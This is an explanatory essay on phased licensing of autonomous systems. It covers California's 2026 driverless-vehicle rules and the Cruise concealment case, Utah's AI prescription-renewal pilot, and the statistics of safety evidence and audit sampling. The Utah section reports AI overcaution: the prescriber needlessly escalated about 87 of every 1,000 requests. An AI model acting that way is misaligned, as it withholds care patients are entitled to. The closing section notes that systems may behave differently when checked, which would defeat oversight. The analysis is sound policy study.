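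Software updates aren't on the list either. An earlier draft had an eighth trigger, which the DMV dropped because it might delay quick updates that help emergency crews disengage a vehicle. The DMV also dropped a duty to resubmit the safety case within ten business days of a material change, after companies objected that the meaning of "material" was unclear. Testing permits last two years, but deployment permits don't expire. A company that never expands may never have to file another safety case unless the DMV asks for one, even if it has replaced most of the software described in the first.

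### Narrowing a permit without revoking it

The 2026 rules let the DMV restrict a permit when a full suspension would be excessive. It can reduce the number of vehicles in an area, keep them off certain roads or out of certain weather, shorten their hours, or require a person in the vehicle again. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), which announced the rules, also lists speed limits, which the regulation doesn't name, though its list is open-ended. For deployed vehicles, the DMV normally gives 30 days' written notice of a restriction. If it finds an imminent hazard, it can act at once, and the restriction stays in force while the company waits for a hearing. The DMV must lift a restriction once it is satisfied, based on the company's data, that the problem is fixed.

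In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a robotaxi for an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket because it had no driver. Since 1 July 2026, officers have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the company, which must send it to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The notice carries no fine, but repeated notices could lead the DMV to restrict the company's permit.

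Emergency officials can also declare an exclusion zone around an incident such as a fire or a shooting. The company then has two minutes to tell its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The regulation's deadline is for sending this instruction, although some coverage, including Cannon's, says the vehicles must be out within two minutes. The duty applies only to vehicles under 10,001 pounds, so it does not cover driverless trucks.

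An order to leave won't help much if the vehicles are already stuck. SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, described an incident with several driverless cars where emergency crews couldn't tell from outside whether the cars would stay still, so they had to build barriers to protect themselves and their patients. The 2026 rules require companies to answer emergency crews' calls within 30 seconds. This helps with one car, but an incident with ten could still occupy a lot of people.

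### A second permit for robotaxis

A robotaxi company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates businesses that carry passengers. The DMV decides whether the vehicle may be on the road, and the CPUC decides whether the company may carry the public in it and charge fares. Covington notes that the 2026 rules leave the CPUC's requirements unchanged.

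The two agencies can make conflicting decisions about the same company. On 10 August 2023 the CPUC voted to let Cruise, which General Motors (GM) controlled, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, charge fares throughout San Francisco at any hour, despite objections from the city's transport and fire officials. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine on its way to an emergency. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, to no more than 50 cars by day and 150 by night, and Cruise agreed. The 2026 rules give the DMV formal power to impose such limits.

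### The Cruise case

On the night of 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over and, according to the DMV's suspension order, dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. She survived with severe injuries.

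Cruise met DMV officials the next day. According to the order, the video they saw ended at the first stop, and Cruise did not disclose any further movement. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency, asked for the rest of the footage and received it on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, saying that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The same day, the CPUC suspended the permit it had issued to Cruise. Cruise kept its DMV permit to test with a driver.

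Cruise maintained that it had shown the DMV the whole video. In January 2024, a law firm that Cruise had hired to investigate reported that staff had tried to play the full video in meetings with regulators, but a poor internet connection had interfered. The staff had not mentioned the dragging aloud, although more than 100 Cruise employees already knew about it. The firm found bad judgement and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise's leaders had tried to deceive regulators.

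Federal authorities took a harsher view of Cruise's written reports, which also left out the dragging. NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty in September 2024. In November Cruise admitted to the Justice Department that it had filed a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine in return for deferred prosecution. It had already settled with the CPUC for $112,500.

These penalties total about $2.1 million, a tiny fraction of the more than $10 billion GM had spent on Cruise. Losing the permits did far more damage. Within days, Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide. It recalled 950 cars, its chief executive resigned, and it cut about a quarter of its staff. It never regained its California driverless permits, and GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

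### Relying on the company's own reports

The permit system worked in that the DMV took the cars off the road 22 days after the crash without proving in court that anyone was liable. But the DMV could act on the dragging only because another agency knew about it. Companies have the most reason to withhold information after a serious crash, when the regulator most needs a full account.

The threat of suspension can make this worse. If an honest report might end the business, staff will be tempted to let a bad video connection hide what happened. Restrictions short of suspension might help, since a company that expects to lose access to a few streets for a month has less reason to hide a fault than one that expects to lose its permit. The 2026 rules pair these milder options with a broad power to suspend a deployment permit over incorrect or misleading information in any submission, including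 routine data reports. Ideally, the DMV would punish concealment much more severely than the fault itself.

The new rules still rely a good deal on companies' cooperation. Each deployed vehicle must store sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision, but in the Cruise case the crucial seconds came after the impact. The DMV can request later footage, but only if it knows there is a reason to ask. It had planned to give companies 72 hours to answer its first questions about an incident and ten days to answer fuller requests. After companies objected, it instead required a "good faith effort" to respond within a reasonable time, though it can set a shorter deadline for a suspected imminent hazard.

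Changes to routine reporting also give companies more discretion. They used to report every disengagement, meaning any time the autonomous mode switched off or the test driver took over. The industry argued that most of these were precautionary or routine, and the California DMV agreed that the figures gave little insight into safety. During testing with a driver, a company now reports a takeover only if the driver was responding to a system failure. The company decides which takeovers qualify, and the data should improve if it does so honestly. Police notices also partly depend on the company, because after a traffic stop the officer leaves the notice in the car and is required to send the DMV a separate copy only if there was no stop.

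The DMV could reduce this dependence by having vehicles automatically send it the raw video from several minutes before any injury crash to several minutes after. It would then have the footage before anyone at the company decided what to show.

### The record since Cruise

Waymo has since become California's main robotaxi company. In December 2025 it filed a federal recall of just over 3,000 vehicles nationwide because their software could let them pass stopped school buses. Waymo estimates that its cars had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places, based on 127 million driverless miles in several cities through September 2025.

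That is a strong result over a large amount of driving. Waymo calculated it, but outsiders can check much of the work because the crash reports are public. The estimate for human drivers is more debatable, since people report only some of their minor crashes. Cruise had also reported good results in April 2023, with 54% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers over its first million driverless miles, but those figures did not reveal the risk that a car might drive off with someone underneath it.

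Crash rates also miss failures in which a car stops in the road without hitting anything. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars sent so many requests for confirmation to remote staff that a backlog formed, and some cars stopped and blocked traffic. Companies must now report such "immobilizations". They must also report hard braking, but only on roads with limits of 35 miles per hour or more. The DMV set this threshold to avoid counting harmless manoeuvres, but it also excludes many of the city streets where robotaxis encounter pedestrians.

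The 2026 rules have had little time to produce results. Police could not issue notices until July, and the first quarterly reports from deployed fleets cover July to September.

### Objections from drivers, manufacturers and Washington

Teamsters California (2026), a union body representing 250,000 workers, called the decision on trucks "reckless" and threatened to go to court. It argues that driverless trucks endanger road users and drivers' jobs, that companies won't fully disclose their safety data, and that a change this large should be decided in the legislature rather than "behind closed doors".

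The complaint about secrecy does not fit well with how the DMV made the rules. A 2012 state law directed the DMV to regulate autonomous vehicles. It received 80 written comments in the first round, heard 30 speakers at a public hearing and then consulted twice more on changes. Legislators had passed a bill in 2023 to keep trained people in heavy driverless vehicles, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying existing law already provided enough oversight.

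The union has a stronger case on safety data. The California DMV says that public-records exemptions and trade-secret law protect confidential business information, and that any outside experts will be under contract to keep it private. Residents may therefore be unable to read the full argument for allowing a driverless truck onto their motorway. The permit rules don't help the union protect jobs, because they cover only whether the vehicles are safe. A truck that drove perfectly would pass, and it would also do the most damage to drivers' employment. To protect those jobs, Californians would need a sectoral prohibition or a separate labour law.

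Manufacturers mostly welcomed the opening to trucks. Cannon quotes supportive executives from two autonomous-trucking companies, Kodiak AI and PlusAI, and the Consumer Technology Association (2025), a trade group, supported the aim of a workable route to deployment. Their objections concerned the burden of compliance. The DMV gave way on requiring a list of every truck route and individual permits for remote assistants, who advise a vehicle but don't drive it. It kept the restriction on trucks using slow local roads, citing homes, schools and crowded city centres. It also rejected complaints that the safety case it required went beyond the industry's usual definition.

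The federal objection concerns jurisdiction, since NHTSA regulates vehicle design. Covington thinks federal law may override parts of California's rules, such as the required light showing that the system is engaged. The DMV reduced its requirements for that light and for manual override systems to what state law already required. Covington also reports that leading state and federal policymakers have promised to overturn or negate the rules.

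According to Sidley, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a bill in Congress, would bar states from restricting the introduction of an automated driving system if its manufacturer had developed a safety case. California also requires a safety case, but its DMV reads it and can refuse the company a permit.

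## What does Utah's staged approval of an AI prescriber show?

In January 2026 Utah began letting an AI system renew prescriptions, under a plan that reduces doctors' review in three phases. Doctronic, the company behind the system, runs a health chatbot and a telehealth clinic. The system asks patients about a medicine they already take and decides whether to renew it. In the first phase, a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. The published results come from that phase, so they provide little evidence of how the AI performs on its own, but the case does show how a state sets up and debates a process for giving an AI more autonomy.

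### A promise not to enforce the law

Utah used a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which an authority waives certain rules for a limited time, rather than rewriting its rules on who may prescribe. Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) set up the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to run the sandbox. A company whose product would break a state rule can apply to the office for a "regulatory mitigation" agreement. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that regulates the occupation must also sign the agreement. The first term can last no more than 12 months.

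Doctronic and two state officials signed their agreement on 23 and 24 October 2025, although the document is still headed "Draft". In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the Division of Professional Licensing promises not to act against the company for unlicensed practice as long as it keeps to the terms. The division makes a similar promise about unprofessional conduct to any doctor whose only role in a renewal is as the named prescriber.

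Doctronic does not technically have a licence, and the office says in its FAQ that an agreement "does not license AI companies to practice a regulated profession". But the agreement functions largely as a licence, because the service would be unlawful without it, its scope is limited, and the state can end it at any time for any reason. Patients can still sue despite the agreement. The office describes the licensing standards for the doctors involved as "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with the division's promise not to enforce some of them.

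Utah can waive only its own rules. According to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), federal law technically doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. This gives Doctronic little protection, because the agreement leaves the company subject to all federal law and the FDA could change its mind.

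### What the AI may renew

The AI may renew a licensed clinician's prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if the drug is on a list of about 190. It can't start a new medicine, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. The list also leaves out injectables and short courses of antibiotics. Many of the listed drugs are routine, such as statins, blood-pressure tablets and vitamin D, but the list also includes antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners such as apixaban, which can cause serious bleeding.

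The original list also included butalbital, a barbiturate that can be habit-forming and is found in some headache tablets. Yet the office promises on its pilot page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that the AI will not handle "controlled or addictive substances". The state has since removed butalbital, along with flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats.

To get a renewal, a patient first proves their identity and photographs the prescription label or pill bottle. The system checks the details against Surescripts, a network with records of the medicines pharmacies have dispensed. The patient then answers questions about their condition, side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the system recommends a renewal. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor, which the agreement calls escalation. The patient can ask for a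 doctor at any point, and so can the pharmacist, who can see that the renewal came from an AI.

Most of the evidence before launch concerned urgent care, not prescription renewals. In its application, Doctronic cited a study, written partly by its founders, of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The AI's first-choice diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Urgent care mostly involves new complaints, while a renewal depends on whether an existing treatment is still right.

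### The three phases

The signed agreement defines the stages by number of patients. For the first 250 patients, a Utah-licensed doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the AI sends renewals straight to the pharmacy, and doctors review every one afterwards. From then on, doctors check 5–10% of renewals each month. The company also analyses escalated cases every quarter and the whole system every year.

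Press accounts differ on both numbers. Medical Economics (2026) gave the first threshold as 250 for each class of drug. This was wrong in January but is now roughly right, because the state has changed the rule. According to the FAQ, each group of medicines now moves up separately, once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved the move. The office describes the old threshold as 250 prescriptions in total, though the agreement specified patients. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10% of cases in phase two, but in the agreement, sampling starts only in phase three.

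Separate groups are an improvement. Under the original rule, 250 patients taking statins and vitamin D could have qualified the AI to renew blood thinners without prior approval, even if it had never handled one. But the size of the improvement depends on how the state draws the groups. The drug list puts aspirin in the same class as apixaban, so if the groups follow those classes, enough aspirin renewals could still move apixaban into phase two.

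Counting prescriptions also makes each threshold easier to reach than counting patients, because a patient who renews four medicines counts four times. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come back almost immediately for a second or third renewal.

In phase two, a patient may collect the wrong medicine before a doctor reviews the AI's decision. State officials say the review must come "soon after" the AI issues the prescription, but the agreement sets no deadline. A mistake with a blood thinner needs to be caught within hours or days.

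### The medical board asks for a suspension

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the office recommending that it suspend the programme immediately, pending further discussion. They had learned of the agreement only after the service went live. In their letter they dated the agreement to 6 January, the day the state announced it in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). But the parties had signed it more than ten weeks earlier, so the state had longer to consult the board than the letter suggests.

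The board's medical objection is that a renewal is a clinical decision. A doctor may need to adjust the dose, look for side effects or notice that the drug has stopped working, and a patient who keeps renewing without an assessment may stay on a poor treatment for years. The American College of Physicians (ACP) made much the same argument in June, adding that a refill request can be a chance to catch a worsening condition.

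Many renewals aren't that careful. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) points out that in conventional primary care, a doctor covering for a colleague often approves requests from a queue with little individual review. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of many medicines without asking the prescriber. Doctronic's *The Status Quo Is the Biggest Risk* cites Robert Wachter, one of the doctors behind the April 2026 licensing proposal, who considers it a waste of doctors' time to make patients call and wait for a statin refill.

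Delay can also hurt people. The office cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting the prescription, including its cost. An AI that renews a prescription in minutes could help with part of that. But about three months into the pilot, the office said it had no robust evidence of benefits yet, because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

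The state refused to suspend the pilot. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (21 April 2026), officials replied that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, so the service already met the standard of care. They reminded the board that its role is advisory and said its members should have agreed on the letter in a public meeting. They also said several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch.

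The state had a good argument for continuing phase one. Because a doctor was approving every renewal, a suspension would have removed little risk and stopped the collection of evidence. But the board was worried about an AI renewing prescriptions on its own, and the state's argument will no longer apply once phase two begins. The state and the board have since formed a joint working group, which comments on new proposals. Giving the board a formal say in whether Doctronic advances to the next phase would be even more useful.

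### The first five months

In May the state published results for the first five months. Fierce Healthcare and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* both report percentages without the number of cases, so readers can't calculate the margin of error. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small.

The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Doctors agreed with 91% of its recommendations and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. A second doctor reviewed those cases. For 97% of all the recommendations, at least one doctor thought renewal was appropriate.

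For every 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend 720 renewals. The first doctor would accept about 655 and query 65. The second doctor would accept about 43 of those 65, bringing the total accepted to 698, or 97% of 720. Both doctors would want more information in the remaining 22 or so.

The 97% is therefore the share of recommendations that at least one of two doctors accepted. The second review could only raise the score, because the second doctor saw only cases that the first had questioned. Two reviewers tossing coins would reach 75% on the same measure. *Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, cites the 97% and calls the review of the pilot "very reasonable". But the 91% is the better guide to how often a doctor would have let the AI's decision stand.

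Some of the 9% may reflect a cautious doctor rather than a bad recommendation, since doctors also disagree with each other. In the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides, the office told the medical board that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. The published percentages can't confirm this. To test it, two doctors would have to judge the same cases independently, including those the first doctor approved.

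All the reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic, which needs good results to move to phase two. They also judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a recent kidney diagnosis and the AI didn't discover it, the AI and the doctor could both approve the renewal, and the case would count as a success.

Doctors thought that 69% of the AI's escalations were appropriate and 31% were overly cautious, which means that the AI unnecessarily held up about 87 requests in every 1,000. The office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it was in no rush to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That would make the service more useful, but the existing results would then come from a more cautious system than the one in use. The agreement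 provides for regular updates but does not require the company to repeat phase one after them.

After about three months, the office reported that it had received no reports of serious incidents from Doctronic or the public. Doctronic rated its disagreements with doctors between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside team that tried to make the system misbehave found potential weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

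When *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) appeared in *JAMA Health Forum* in March, the state had no plan for an independent evaluation. The office has since started one to check the company's data. Its slides for the board list the evaluation as "initiated", and neither the slides nor the FAQ reports any findings.

### Should the AI see a patient's medical record?

Surescripts can show that a pharmacy dispensed a drug, but not that a recent kidney test showed the drug was unsafe for the patient. In its memorandum of 6 May 2026, the office considered three responses. It could allow a renewal only if Doctronic obtained the patient's health record or the patient had a free video appointment. It could require Doctronic to recommend both and record why patients declined. Or it could leave the pilot unchanged.

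The office recommended the second option. It cited an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and a strict rule could exclude many of the people the pilot is supposed to help. It also argued that emergency doctors, telehealth services and pharmacists already work without full records.

An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know them, which weakens the comparison. The office partly concedes this in its memorandum, where it acknowledges that missing records matter most in the care of long-term conditions, which is the care Doctronic provides.

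Its other reasons are also weak. It argues that the drug list already leaves out the medicines for which records matter most, but it names kidney function as relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug on the list, and proposes requiring current laboratory results before the AI renews blood thinners. It also relies on a doctor reviewing every renewal, which happens only in phase one. The state could reasonably leave records optional for now and require them for the riskier drugs before phase two.

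The memorandum also proposed screening questions about bleeding before each blood-thinner renewal, followed by a doctor's visit at around 90 days. It also addressed Doctronic's terms of service, which purported to remove most of the legal remedies that the agreement had preserved for patients. The terms stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. Its slides list changes to the terms among the improvements.

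### Who decides when the AI is ready?

The office decides whether Doctronic moves from phase one to phase two. It is also responsible for encouraging innovation, and it set up the pilot it is judging. State law requires it to audit companies during their agreements, and it says it verifies the key figures. But the figures come from the company, whose doctors decide whether the AI was right.

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase. The first list covers how many requests the AI approves, how often doctors agree with it and whether prescriptions reach the pharmacy. Later phases add requests for human review, patient satisfaction and speed. None of these measures has a pass mark, and California's rules for driverless vehicles also lack pass marks.

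Officials told the medical board that the AI must show "consistent safety" before phase two, but did not define the term. The office could advance the system at an 80% agreement rate or hold it back at 99% without breaching the terms of the agreement.

Newer pilots have firmer rules. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the state announced three more pilots in October 2026, which could eventually let AI provide care plans and medicines without human review. The FAQ sets out the requirements for "care pathway" pilots, in which AI diagnoses and treats a narrow set of medical conditions. One of these systems, from Nolla Health, may prescribe creams and gels for mild acne.

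| | Doctronic's signed agreement | Care pathway pilots |
|---|---|---|
| First-phase review | One licensed doctor | Two independent licensed doctors |
| To reach phase two | 250 patients, later changed to 250 prescriptions per drug group; no pass mark | At least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops" across hundreds of cases |
| Phase-two review | Every renewal for 1,000 patients, with no deadline | Weekly |
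| Phase-three sample | 5–10% a month | At least 10% a month |
| After a serious injury | Report it, with no deadline | Report it within 24 hours and return to full human review |

A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy, that must prevent the AI from treating the patient on its own. The newer rules also return the system to full review automatically after serious harm. Doctronic's agreement has no such rule, although the office can modify or end the pilot at any time.

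Even a 95% pass mark would not settle Doctronic's case, because the first doctor's 91% would fail and the two-doctor figure of 97% would pass. The office would also have to specify in advance which figure counted, and it should have doctors with no financial connection to the company make the judgement. Utah published the phases and measures, which is more than many regulators do with a trial, but it didn't set the standard for promotion before the results came in. It also changed the volume threshold during the pilot, though the change probably made promotion harder overall.

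Outside scrutiny is increasing. The state has hired University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and others to test tools and report back, according to Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). The office says approved outside evaluators will also vet new proposals, about 40 of which were waiting when it presented to the medical board.

Doctronic was still in phase one seven months into the partnership, when Fierce Healthcare reported on the pilot, and the FAQ doesn't record any drug group moving to a later phase since. So the state approved pilots that can start new treatments while its published evidence on renewals still came from a system that needed a doctor to approve each one. Doctronic's initial term ended in October 2026. The office has to make a new decision for the pilot to continue, and it could add the missing pass marks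 then.

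## How much evidence should each step require, and when is a good record misleading?

Utah will consider lighter supervision for its AI prescriber after 250 prescriptions in a drug group, and California asks for 50,000 miles before a car may test without a driver. A short calculation shows how much risk remains after a clean run of any length, but it assumes that the system stays the same, that its mistakes are independent, and that it behaves the same whether or not anyone is checking. All three assumptions are doubtful for current AI systems, so even a long record can mislead.

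### What a clean run proves

Suppose an AI system makes a harmful decision in a proportion *p* of its cases. If the cases are independent, the chance that it gets through one without harm is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it gets through *n* in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. By convention, statisticians rule out a value of *p* "with 95% confidence" if a system that bad would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The borderline value solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so

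*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For more than a few dozen cases this is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Clean cases | Highest failure rate still plausible | Harmful decisions per 10,000 cases at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 119 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

A regulator who wants to show that fewer than one decision in 10,000 is harmful needs about 30,000 clean cases. A test of 250 is very weak, because a prescriber that makes dangerous renewals 1% of the time would still have about an 8% chance of making none in 250 cases.

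Each failure raises the number of cases required. With one harmful decision in the record, the same target takes about 47,000 cases, and with two it takes about 63,000. The regulator has to announce beforehand whether a failure ends the trial or lengthens it. Otherwise a company could abandon each bad run and start again, and a system with a 5% chance of passing each attempt has a better than even chance of passing at least once in 14.

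Luck can also mislead a regulator with many applicants. Utah, for instance, has had about 40 proposals waiting at once. If 40 systems each failed in 1.2% of cases, about two would complete 250 cases without a failure. Those two would look like the best although they were no better than the rest.

### Why test miles can't measure deaths

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report. The American traffic death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

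The death rate changes from year to year, but this hardly affects the argument. At 1.0 deaths per 100 million miles, the required distance would be 300 million miles, and at 1.3 it would be 230 million. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances required for more common events and for showing that a vehicle is 20% better than human drivers.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles, 2013 | Clean miles needed to show a rate no worse | Miles needed to show a 20% improvement |
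|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The last column allows for failures along the way and gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

California requires a light driverless vehicle to complete at least 100,000 test miles, half of them with a test driver. Assessing the death rate would take 275 million miles, which is 2,750 times that minimum and 275 times the million miles required of trucks. The minimum is also too short to assess ordinary crashes. If a car completed its 50,000 driverless miles without a crash, that would rule out only rates above about 6,000 crashes per 100 million miles, more than 30 times the human rate. The DMV therefore has to rely mainly on the safety case in its decision, while the miles are mainly useful for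 catching gross faults.

Waymo's 127 million driverless miles are more than enough to detect a large difference in crashes or injuries, but less than half the distance needed to assess deaths. Showing an improvement as small as 5% in the death rate would take 215 billion miles. Measuring a fleet's death rate to within 20%, if that rate were close to the human one, would require observing about 96 deaths, so the public would already have suffered the harm the test was supposed to prevent.

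The human benchmark is also uncertain, because people fail to report many crashes, and it changes over time. American traffic deaths per 100 million miles fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. If testing takes years, a self-driving vehicle that matches human drivers from the year testing began could still be worse than drivers in the year it ends.

A regulator could accept less certainty. Kalra and Paddock note that carmakers sometimes use 50% confidence for components, which would cut the 275 million miles to about 64 million. But a vehicle worse than the benchmark might then pass almost half the time. Kalra and Paddock instead recommend pilot studies and rules designed from the start to collect evidence and be revised as it comes in. A trust-scaled licence is one way to write such rules.

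### What an audit can catch

The 3/*n* rule holds only if someone would notice every harmful decision. If each harmful decision has a chance *d* of being noticed, the bound becomes roughly 3/(*dn*). When auditors review 10% of cases, *d* is at most 0.1, so a system must handle at least 300,000 cases before an audit that finds no harm can support a claim that the harm rate is below one in 10,000.

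Suppose a system makes ten harmful decisions in a month and auditors check a random 10% of its cases. Each harmful decision has a 90% chance of not being reviewed, so the chance that auditors miss all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%. They have about a 65% chance of seeing at least one. If they check 5%, the lower end of Utah's planned range, that chance falls to about 40%. At a 10% sampling rate, the system would have to make 29 harmful decisions before the auditors had a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

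Those figures hold only if reviewers recognise every mistake they are shown. If they recognise four in five, the 65% falls to about 57%.

A regulator can get more from the same number of reviews by concentrating on dangerous cases. Suppose there are 1,000 renewals a month, 100 of them for blood thinners, and enough staff to review 100. A random sample would include about ten blood-thinner renewals. Reviewers could instead check 50 blood-thinner renewals and 50 of the other 900. Suppose also that ten of the month's decisions are harmful. If all ten involved blood thinners, the chance of catching at least one would rise from 65% to about 99.9%. If they all involved other medicines, it would fall from 65% to about 44%. This drop is the reason to keep some random checks everywhere, since nobody knows in advance where every fault lies.

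### Evidence from before the trial

The calculation so far assumes no prior knowledge of the system. Engineers usually have some, from its design, laboratory tests or an earlier version. Bayesian statistics combines this knowledge with new results, but the answer can depend heavily on how optimistic the assessor was at the start.

Lorenzo Strigini of City, University of London, and colleagues developed a more cautious approach called conservative Bayesian inference. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) presents a version for driverless cars. The assessor makes only a limited claim about the failure rate, such as being 80% sure that it is below one in 10,000. Many sets of beliefs fit that claim, and the method uses the one that gives the least reassuring answer.

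In the simplest version, an assessor has confidence *θ* that the failure rate is no higher than some very low value *ε*, and wants to show that it is no higher than a more modest value *p*. After *n* clean cases, the lowest justified confidence is

*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)^*n*].

The numerator is the chance that a good system would produce the clean run, weighted by the assessor's initial confidence that the system is good. The denominator adds the chance that a system just bad enough to fail the standard would produce it too.

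Let *ε* be one in 10,000 and *p* be one in 1,000. Without prior evidence, the standard method needs about 3,000 clean cases for 95% confidence. An assessor who begins 90% sure needs about 830, one who begins 80% sure needs about 1,730, and one who begins 50% sure needs about 3,270, slightly more than the standard method. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of 95% don't mean quite the same thing, but it shows that prior evidence can save a lot of testing only if it is strong.

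The 80% needs to be justified, which is difficult for AI. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) observe in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that machine learning rules out most established methods of gaining assurance, which makes evidence from operation more important. An engineer can justify a strong belief about a simple chlorine controller by inspecting it, but justifying one about a general language model that renews prescriptions is much harder. A regulator shouldn't take the 80% on trust from the company that wants the licence.

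### Letting volume grow with the record

Expanding slowly is the other way to reduce the burden. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) gives an example from aircraft software. An aircraft type might make between 100 million and a billion flights over its life, but might make only 1,000 test flights before certification, which is too few to predict a billion. The paper argues that certification initially needs to support confidence in only, say, the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, they become evidence for the next six months with a larger fleet.

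The 3/*n* rule can be used to set how quickly a licence expands. After *n* clean cases, the highest plausible failure rate is about 3/*n*. If the licence then allows *m* more cases, a system failing at that rate would make about 3*m*/*n* harmful decisions. Doubling the total at each step makes *m* equal to *n*, which keeps that number at about three. Starting from 250 clean cases, seven doublings without a failure would bring the total to 32,000, enough to support a failure rate of one in 10,000. Going directly from 250 cases to 50,000 would risk about 600 harmful decisions.

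For this to work, reviewers would have to keep checking the new cases, at least after the event. If they checked only a tenth of them, the record would grow much more slowly than the service, and the licence would have to widen more slowly too. The rule also needs a limit on volume, whereas California's permit doesn't limit fleet growth.

### How airliners earned longer routes

For decades, aviation regulators have used measured reliability to expand what airlines may do. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) long required twin-engine airliners to stay within 60 minutes' flying time of a suitable airport, because an aircraft that lost one engine would depend entirely on the other. In 1985 it began to approve routes up to 120 minutes from a suitable airport, and in 1988 up to 180. These rules became known as ETOPS, for extended-range twin-engine operations.

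The FAA based the permission on how often engines shut down in flight across the world fleet of that aircraft and engine. The threshold was about 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours for 120-minute routes and 0.02 for 180-minute routes. Rules adopted in 2007 set 0.01 for routes beyond 180 minutes. The fleet normally needed at least 250,000 engine-hours of experience. In that time, a fleet at the 120-minute threshold would have had about 12 shutdowns, and one at the 180-minute threshold about five, so regulators had actual shutdowns to count.

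Counting single engine shutdowns avoided the problem that Kalra and Paddock found with road deaths. Double engine failures are far too rare to measure directly, but single shutdowns are common enough, and their rate can be used to estimate the risk of a double failure. At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, the chance that the remaining engine fails during a three-hour diversion is about six in 100,000.

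The arithmetic holds only if the engines fail independently. A mechanic who makes the same mistake on both engines can cause both to fail, so ETOPS maintenance rules restrict airlines from having one person do the same job on both in a single visit. Evidence gathered before an aircraft enters service can also count. In 1995 the FAA approved the Boeing 777 for 180-minute routes before it had carried passengers in service, after an extensive programme of special tests.

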